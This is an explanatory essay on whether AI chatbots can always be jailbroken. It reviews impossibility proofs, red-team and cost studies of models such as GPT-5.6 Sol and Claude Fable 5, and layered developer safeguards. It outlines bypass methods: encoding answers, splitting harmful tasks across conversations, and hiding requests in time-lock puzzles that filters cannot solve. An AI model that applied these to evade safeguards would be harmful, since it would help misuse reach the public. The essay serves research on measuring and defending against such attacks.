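One obstacle arises when requests involve computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. For example, a program might do something forbidden only after another calculation finishes. Judging that program requires knowing whether the calculation ever ends, and no general method can determine that. A filter meant to catch every harmful program would face the same problem.

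The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people write, which is roughly what antivirus software aims for. But Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

Their second argument holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden if the reader can decode it. Suppose a filter allows a recipe for soup and forbids a recipe for poison. Some code turns the poison recipe into the exact words of the soup recipe. A filter that sees only the answer cannot detect whether the reader is using that code, so to be safe it must block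 the soup recipe too. The same reasoning applies to every other harmless text, so a consistent filter must block everything or nothing.

The code in the soup example would be impractical in a real attack, because the user would need the poison recipe to construct it. A real attacker has to choose a code without knowing the answer, and the model has to apply it without mistakes. The proof also covers only filters that read the answer alone. A filter that reads the request as well, like Anthropic's newer classifier, may detect the user setting up the code. Glukhov and colleagues agree that their strict result doesn't apply to such a filter.

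Their third argument is that a harmful task can be split into harmless parts, which they call mosaic prompting. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that ordinary software also needs. Someone could ask for these in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. The filter might judge each request correctly and still miss the person's purpose, because it isn't visible in any one conversation. Blocking every part would make the model useless to programmers.

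In the most extreme version, a filter allows only two answers, and a user who can make the model choose between them extracts a forbidden text one binary digit per conversation. A 2,000-character page, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 conversations, which a developer that kept any records would almost certainly notice.

Ordinary splitting takes fewer requests but more knowledge, because the person must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so it is most useful to someone who is already fairly expert. If the parts are as small as single letters, the person has to know the whole text beforehand and gains nothing.

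Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to split up a request, because the same work is useful to both attackers and defenders. In June 2026, Willison followed a dispute over whether asking Claude Fable 5 to "fix this code" was a jailbreak.

### Why a cheap filter can miss what a model understands

Filters usually run on much less computing power than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that attackers can exploit this difference.

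Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to open. To open the kind they use, a computer takes a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by a large number n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't make it faster. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give n, and can use them as a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that nobody else has a comparable shortcut, but they haven't proved it. Quantum computers could break this kind of puzzle, although researchers have proposed others that may withstand them.

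The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some second source of prompts which make that model produce harmful output, and which no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not. Writing an innocent prompt involves many arbitrary choices, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make them instead of making them at random. The model can recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it and carry out the request. The filter cannot distinguish the puzzle from random choices without solving it, so the prompt looks as innocent as any other.

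This proves that a suitable model exists, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one. Ball and colleagues designed their model to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and acknowledge that its behaviour may be "contrived". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) nevertheless reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The results do rule out an external filter that needs little computation and is guaranteed to work for every model it might be attached to, but they don't establish that every product now on sale has a jailbreak its filter can't detect.

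Ball and colleagues reply that flaws which look artificial in theory have caused real losses before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, in which someone stole more than $60 million through a weakness once regarded as a theoretical edge case. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds some small experiments, in which two publicly available filters let through 34% and 79% of about 1,100 known jailbreak prompts. When the prompts were disguised in ways that took some effort to decode, the figures rose as high as 88% and 92%. These were small filters, so the results are weak evidence about a larger one trained on such disguises. But they show that the difference in computing power matters outside the proof.

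A second theorem concerns filters that read the answer. It proves that even when the filter is more powerful than the model, there can be harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from safe ones, given a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The idea is that some harm becomes clear only from its consequences, as with a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build. The second theorem is less relevant to jailbreaks than the first, because developers mostly fear jailbreaks that produce instructions a person can follow, and a filter can usually understand those too.

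### A jailbreak exists, or a jailbreak is affordable

All three groups prove that some bypass exists, or that some filter must be imperfect, but not that a bypass is easy to find. Similarly, every combination lock has a combination that opens it. Someone trying one combination per second would open a four-digit lock in under three hours, but would need more than 30,000 years to try every combination on a twelve-digit lock.

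Wolf and colleagues come closest to estimating how much effort a jailbreak takes, since their formula gives the length of the prompt. But a short prompt can still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess. They got their own prompts from a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave, which an ordinary customer of a closed model may not have. Anyone can write a few disagreeable sentences to make a model disagreeable, but an attacker who wants help with a pathogen might already need some of that knowledge to write several sentences typical of an accurate answer.

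Theory therefore only partly supports the claim that every chatbot can be jailbroken. The theorems give reason to believe that jailbreaks exist, if their assumptions hold for real models. Only testing can show whether a determined person can find them. An existence proof could not have predicted how widely FAR.AI's cost estimates would differ from one model to another.

The theorems also cover only prompts and answers, leaving out surrounding safeguards such as accounts that a developer can suspend and records that someone can review. Under the theorems, a filter fails if a single harmful prompt gets through, even though an attacker who needed 100 attempts gave the developer 99 earlier chances to notice. Developers can also restrict access to a dangerous capability so that unknown people cannot reach it even with a jailbreak.

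Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem rather than something a better classifier will eventually solve. Security engineers expect some defences to fail, and they use access controls and user monitoring to limit the damage. Neither measure is complete. A person who spreads harmless-looking requests over several accounts is hard to detect, and suspending an account doesn't take back an answer the person has already copied.

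### The case that engineering will solve it

There is a good case that today's jailbreaks work because safety methods are immature, and that better methods will stop them. Refusals depend on the first few words of an answer partly because nobody had trained models to refuse later in one. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Safety training then affected more of the answer, and the models often resisted common attacks better.

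*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on this work by training models in stages. Across three models, the method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. The improvement was almost as large well into the answer, where the effect of ordinary safety training tends to fade. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer.

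*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers another reason for optimism. It found that the longer a harmful answer gets, the more clearly the model's internal activity distinguishes it from a harmless one. The signal is easiest to read at the special markers that normally introduce the model's reply. If the model already contains the information needed to stop, developers can work on making that information control what it writes, instead of teaching it to recognise harm from scratch.

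The impossibility results don't prove that defenses inside the model will fail. Wolf and colleagues' result doesn't cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, and they recommend such methods as a way forward. Glukhov and colleagues exclude filters that read this activity, though they doubt such filters could offer guarantees. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from outside the model, which is a reason to work on the inside. This is a developer's best option, since it has full access to its own model.

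The weak point in this case is how researchers measure progress. A defence that does very well against the attacks its designers knew about can still do badly against a new one. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human red-teamers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model that resists individual attack techniques can still fail when they are combined. It reports that the results support the mismatched-generalisation explanation from 2023.

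Some of the causes also look much easier to fix than others. Shallow refusals and role confusion are faults that a better model could avoid. But when a skilled person collects harmless parts and assembles them into something harmful, the model has made no mistake that further training could correct. The developer can make it refuse more of the parts, but it will then also refuse more people who want them for ordinary reasons.

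Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognising a speaker and remembering an attack, which suggests that a fairer test of any new defence is to reword the attacks it blocks. Rewording should make no difference if the model has learned to track where text comes from. If a reworded attack works, the developer has fixed one jailbreak but not the underlying weakness.

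## How hard are current models to jailbreak?

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every model it has tested. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right, because the result of a jailbreak test depends on the attacker as well as the model. A score means little without knowing who attacked, what they could see and how long they kept trying.

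### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic first invited outside red-teamers to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the pair of filters it described in January 2025. The red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on it, Sharma and colleagues estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the test showed little about how hard it would be to jailbreak a version Anthropic could sell.

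The team then built the version that stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, which was cheaper to run and more permissive. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, or about one in 260, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a busy service, those increases would annoy many users and add a lot to running costs.

Anthropic next challenged the public to break the system, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* puts the total human effort at over 3,700 hours, with only one fully successful attack. Many people shared those hours, and the person who succeeded spent only a fraction of them, so dividing the hours by the number of successes overstates how much time a talented attacker needs.

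In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack, developed over months of research, had found universal jailbreaks against both these classifiers and the one that screens requests to GPT-5.

Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's newer system in 2026. A lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing power. This helped cut computation to a fortieth of what the team's first combined classifier needed. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. After more than 1,700 hours of further red-teaming, the team reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks.

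These are a company's tests of its own product. The reduction in cost matters at least as much as the improvement in resistance, because a competitor may leave out a safeguard that annoys customers or raises computing costs by a quarter.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Davies compared the time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The first took his team about ten minutes because a public attack they already knew worked on it. The second took more than seven hours. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

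The figure comes from one pair of models, and it partly compares looking up an attack with inventing one. Once the public attack stopped working, any new method was bound to take much longer than ten minutes. But Davies's team had been attacking models for two years and kept developing more sophisticated attacks. If they were improving and still needed more time, the safeguards must have improved faster than the hours alone suggest.

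Progress was also uneven. Davies found that some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. On a single model, jailbreaks took five hours for biology and ten minutes for other subjects. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks in a competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan AI, in which people attacked models in many different situations. Davies said that people in the field once hoped models would eventually understand the situation well enough to refuse. To test this, he compared each model's resistance in the competition with its score on a benchmark of difficult science questions. A straight line fitted to the data had an R² of 0.097, which means that differences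 in capability account for about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. This fits the argument in *Jailbroken* that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. A company that stops investing can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more intelligent.

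MLCommons found a similar weakness across a much wider set of models. All 39 models it tested scored worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use, though this doesn't show that each has a universal jailbreak.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it also worked when the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

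OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The six-hour figure applies to the earlier version, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the update was enough.

OpenAI put more effort into testing its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one standard AI chip.

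The company tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the blocking safeguards off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes.

The first pair of numbers shows that Sol lost almost no accuracy when jailbroken, whereas Claude Opus 4 lost a large part of its accuracy under the disguises that Anthropic tested. A jailbreak therefore can't be relied on to make a model too inaccurate to be dangerous. The final zero is reassuring only about this one jailbreak, because OpenAI knew exactly what it was defending against when it made the changes.

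Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Sol for more than a month before launch. OpenAI gave them information that no customer gets, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and instant feedback on which messages its classifiers had flagged. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

AISI tested Sol over several rounds and reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which tried to fix them before the next round. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. Many took only hours to develop. Some supported long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

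OpenAI had little to gain from publishing this, so there is no obvious reason to doubt it. But AISI had help that a criminal would lack. Like the private testers, it could read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see what the classifiers had flagged. It also had the exact wording of the policy that the monitor enforces. An ordinary attacker has to guess which safeguard caused a refusal, and so wastes far more attempts.

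The card also suggests why cyber remained the weak spot. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. Dual use probably explains part of the difference, because it makes cyber requests especially hard to judge.

### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI instead tested every model with the same attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

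The attacks were meant to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half were requests for technical information with little innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on all 72, using FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak on the full set.

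| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the ones the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and the random and expert searches tended to succeed in the same domains, so the expert was apparently finding the same weaknesses more reliably.

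The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack. But newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

### What the dollars measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing its spending on attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies totals of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there. If many of the successful attacks are slight variations on one idea, the average also makes the model look easier to break than it is.

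Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost to a careful attacker, who tries each technique on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first that proves reliable. The calculation counts near-duplicate techniques as less than separate discoveries. Breaking Grok 4.5 would cost this attacker from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 in chemistry to $581 in cyber. An attacker who skipped the initial test on a few requests would pay several times more.

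The two measures differ even on where Grok 4.5 is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts its price in cyber at $24, the lowest of any domain, but on the second measure cyber is its most expensive domain apart from biology. Grok still costs less than Gemini on both measures, and that order held under every change the team made to its assumptions, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any particular dollar figure.

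The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this. In biology, neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the random search found none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A separate check by Timm and colleagues helps explain why. They sent the same harmful requests to each model without any jailbreak and recorded how many the company's systems blocked before the model began to write. Grok's systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and Gemini's blocked nearly all of them, but neither blocked any of the cyber requests. Both companies had evidently set up this kind of blocking for biology but not for cyber.

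Anthropic's systems blocked every request to Fable 5 in all five domains. But every request in the test was harmful, so the result doesn't show how many harmless ones the same systems would block. Anthropic had deliberately set a wide safety margin for the model. OpenAI's systems blocked most biology and cyber requests to Sol in advance, but very few in chemistry. Sol still resisted all the chemical jailbreaks, so the model's own refusals or some later check must have stopped the rest.

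FAR.AI used an automated grader to judge whether jailbreaks had worked. Its red-teamers also labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the grader's. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real ones. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%, below the bar for a universal jailbreak. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

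The grader's error rate on the strongest models is unknown. People checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks, so the check couldn't measure how often the grader misses one.

The grader also judged whether an answer was specific, relevant and compliant, but not whether it was correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters less than it used to, because recent research found that more capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. OpenAI's CyberGym result is consistent with that finding. But the test would still count a jailbreak as successful if the model wrote fluent, detailed instructions for a chemical process that doesn't work.

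### What 1,000 failures can prove

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and Sol is based on an upper limit for the jailbreak success rate, because no attempts succeeded and there was nothing to average. After 1,000 failures in a row, that limit is about 3 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose that a share p of all the attacks in the pool would work on a model. A randomly chosen attack fails with probability 1 − p, and 1,000 independent choices all fail with probability (1 − p)^1000. We want the largest p that would still make so many failures reasonably likely. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%:

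(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 1000 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. The same steps give a limit of about 3/n for any number of tests n, hence the rule's name. With 100 failed attacks and no successes, the limit would be 3%, and with 10,000 it would be 0.03%.

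FAR.AI's building blocks make more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The result is therefore compatible with Fable 5 having hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks or none. It shows only that someone who picks combinations at random should expect a long search.

FAR.AI converted that long search into a minimum cost of $14,200 for breaking Fable 5 or Sol in any domain, or Grok or Gemini in biology. This figure reflects how much searching the team did before giving up, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol, or whether breaking either would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

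The rule also applies only to the pool that the sample came from. If a burglar tries 1,000 random keys from a drawer and none opens the door, he learns something about the other keys in the drawer but not whether he could pick the lock. The rule doesn't even apply to the 500 chosen attacks, because the expert did not draw them at random.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are adjusted according to how the model responds, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where attacks fixed in advance tend to stop making progress.

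### How Sol held in one test and fell in another

AISI and FAR.AI tested Sol within weeks of each other and got opposite results, but they had set it very different challenges.

| | AISI, as described by OpenAI | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Developed over several rounds against Sol itself | Fixed in advance and identical for every model |
| View of the safeguards | The monitor's reasoning, the policy's exact wording and instant classifier results | What a paying customer sees |
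| Tasks | Cyber misuse, including long agent tasks | Chat requests in five domains |
| Version of Sol | Before launch, with fixes between rounds | The launched version, in the week of 13 July |
| Universal jailbreaks | At least one in every round | None in 1,500 attacks |

The most important difference is probably that AISI's experts could see why an attempt failed and improve the next one, which isn't possible with a collection of ready-made attacks. GPT-5.5 also resisted everything FAR.AI tried, even though AISI had already broken it in six hours, which lends some support to this explanation.

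The timing could also explain part of the gap. FAR.AI tested Sol after OpenAI had spent weeks fixing whatever AISI and the private red-teamers reported. OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 after AISI broke it. AISI's own jailbreaks may therefore no longer have worked on the models FAR.AI tested, though AISI expected to find more like them.

A skilled attacker might spend much less than FAR.AI's floor of $14,200. AISI needed six hours with GPT-5.5, and a red-teamer who charges, say, $300 an hour would charge $1,800 for that time. FAR.AI's figure is a reasonable estimate for someone who runs its toolkit and waits.

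But few attackers have the access AISI had. A criminal using an ordinary account can't read the monitor's reasoning, and repeated flagged attempts may get the account suspended. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to make jailbreaking slow and risky, and AISI was deliberately given access that removed much of that difficulty. Its results are better evidence that jailbreaks exist than of how long a criminal would take to find one.

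A test between these two would settle the question. It would give skilled people ordinary accounts that could be banned, let them adapt their attacks, and count the hours they needed. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 came fairly close to this, and participants needed thousands of hours between them to produce one universal jailbreak. Without a similar test of Sol, the best estimate is that an expert needs longer to break it than the few hours AISI often needed, but nobody has shown how much longer.

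### Newer models on a common scale

F5, a technology company that sells security products, regularly scores models on their resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (August 2026), Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. This matches FAR.AI's results, although both tests rely on well-known attacks and so might miss the same weaknesses.

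The order changed in a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which includes newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 is first with a score of 98.00. Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 92.30 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 92.00. GPT-6 Luna is tenth with 89.15. Differences of a point or less between the leaders are too small to support strong conclusions, particularly since the index covers only common attacks.

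The larger changes in rank are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is ninth, eight places below its predecessor, which is further evidence that newer models don't automatically resist attacks better. Grok rose from last place to third within two version numbers. xAI may have finally built the defences its competitors already had, or it may have trained Grok against the kinds of attack that indexes like this one use. In the second case, an adaptive attacker might find it little harder to jailbreak than before.

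## What do developers rely on if jailbreaks are expected?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them and step in before anyone used them at scale. OpenAI took much the same position on GPT-5.6 a month later. Both companies rely on defence in depth: they stack several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

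When developers stack several safeguards, the stack as a whole needs the "extremely high degrees of reliability" that OpenAI called for in 2023, but no single safeguard does. Whether the stack reaches that level depends largely on how often the safeguards fail at the same time.

### Stopping the answer

Refusal training is the innermost layer, since it changes the model itself. OpenAI measured this layer separately by scoring only GPT-5.6 Sol's own responses to biology prompts. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%, but it handled 98.9% of harmless questions without an unnecessary refusal, up from 91.7%. OpenAI could accept this trade-off more easily than a developer with no other safeguards might have, because other systems also check the answers.

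Refusals are much less reliable under deliberate attack, so developers add classifiers that read requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. This denies an attacker the strongest capabilities, and someone whose innocent question is flagged usually still gets a decent answer.

OpenAI has also begun to monitor the model's internal activity with activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the numbers Sol computes as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to block it. A disguised request may get past a filter that reads only the words, but the model has to understand the request to answer it, so its internal activity may reveal what is really being asked. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI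 has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

### The safety margin

A classifier that blocks only clearly harmful requests will miss some it should have blocked, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
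| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

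The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk requests, but it also catches some benign ones. It can block many harmless requests because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million cybersecurity requests, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A narrow setting blocks 90 of those, along with 1,000 harmless requests. A wider setting blocks 99, along with 50,000 harmless requests. The wider setting therefore blocks about 5,400 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine additional harmful requests would have shut down a hospital, but not if all nine would have achieved little.

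At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the older model, Opus 4.8, but the safeguards affected users unevenly. Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would often have got Opus 4.8's answer. The classifier that Anthropic added in June then flagged more routine coding and debugging. OpenAI made a similar choice with Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

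In return, the margin gives the developer some room for error. A technique that makes the classifier slightly less accurate will probably unblock only harmless work. The margin offers much less protection against a universal jailbreak, which also unblocks the harmful requests it was meant to keep out of reach. Security testers who follow the rules then get worse help than criminals who use the jailbreak.

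### Watching accounts over time

Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts, so developers also look for patterns in an account's activity. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may have automated systems or people review it. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. Businesses that serve many people through one account can label each person's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest.

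OpenAI calls banning accounts "a coarse tool", since defenders and attackers often do similar things. A ban also achieves little if the person can easily open another account or use someone else's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen from business customers.

A developer has to keep records to find patterns across requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for businesses that had used its models with no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. Staff can read the stored conversations only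 in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags one, and a log records every access.

Many customers objected to the policy. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't use the models under it, and Microsoft restricted internal use. Less than three months after introducing the policy, Anthropic announced a replacement that will let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems can scan the records there and send any warnings to the customer's staff.

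Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and its successors for their own internal work with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* added Fable 5.2 to its list in November 2026 and extended the exemption to it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, and the company can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a comparable system and acknowledged that the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually.

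For the exempt customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up a safeguard that it considered necessary in June. A large bank is unlikely to attack anyone, but a criminal with a bank employee's stolen login would benefit from the missing safeguard. The new system should help in that case, because the bank's security team will want to know about the theft. It would help less if the customer ignored the warnings or was itself the attacker. Even with full retention, Anthropic normally deletes unflagged records after 30 days, and a patient attacker can spread the work over a longer period.

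### Finding jailbreaks before criminals do

Developers also pay or invite people to report jailbreaks. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its models continuously after release. When it learns of a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards and tests them again.

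Developers can patch jailbreaks much as they patch other software, but a patch only stops future use. It can't recall instructions someone has already copied or disable an exploit the model has already written. Patching therefore protects best against projects that need the model's help for months. Developers also have to learn about a jailbreak before they can patch it, and a criminal with a working technique has good reason to keep it secret.

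### Who gets the strongest version

Defenders need some of the same help that developers want to keep from attackers, so both companies offer different levels of access. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic also divides access by subject. When it launched Fable 5, it planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

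OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Members get more help with work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individual members who don't turn on stronger account security lose access to the most cyber-capable models.

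These programmes let some defenders do work that the safety margin would otherwise block. But a small charity or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company. Restricting access also works only as well as the safeguards on the public version. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners.

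Keeping a model from the public is a firmer barrier. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model without access to it, but they could still steal a partner's credentials or the model's files. Anyone with the files could run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. OpenAI's safeguards include protection against such theft.

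### Why OpenAI thinks one jailbreak is not enough

OpenAI released Sol even though AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing. It argues that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards can interrupt the chain at many points. The company worries most about three kinds of cyberattack: breaking into industrial control systems, using an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and stealing billions from international banks. It expects that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model to get meaningful help with any of these.

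OpenAI argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's effort would grow exponentially. If an attack takes 100 exchanges and each jailbreak works 95% of the time, the chance that all 100 work on the first attempt is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

That calculation assumes that a single failure ends the attack. An attacker who can retry would need about 105 attempts on average, including about five failures, so the effort would hardly rise. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on failures being noticed and having consequences, such as a ban or a more restrictive setting.

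A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further, because the attacker no longer needs a new technique for each exchange. OpenAI accepts this, so it concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. But some of AISI's jailbreaks supported long agent tasks, which is what the chain was supposed to prevent.

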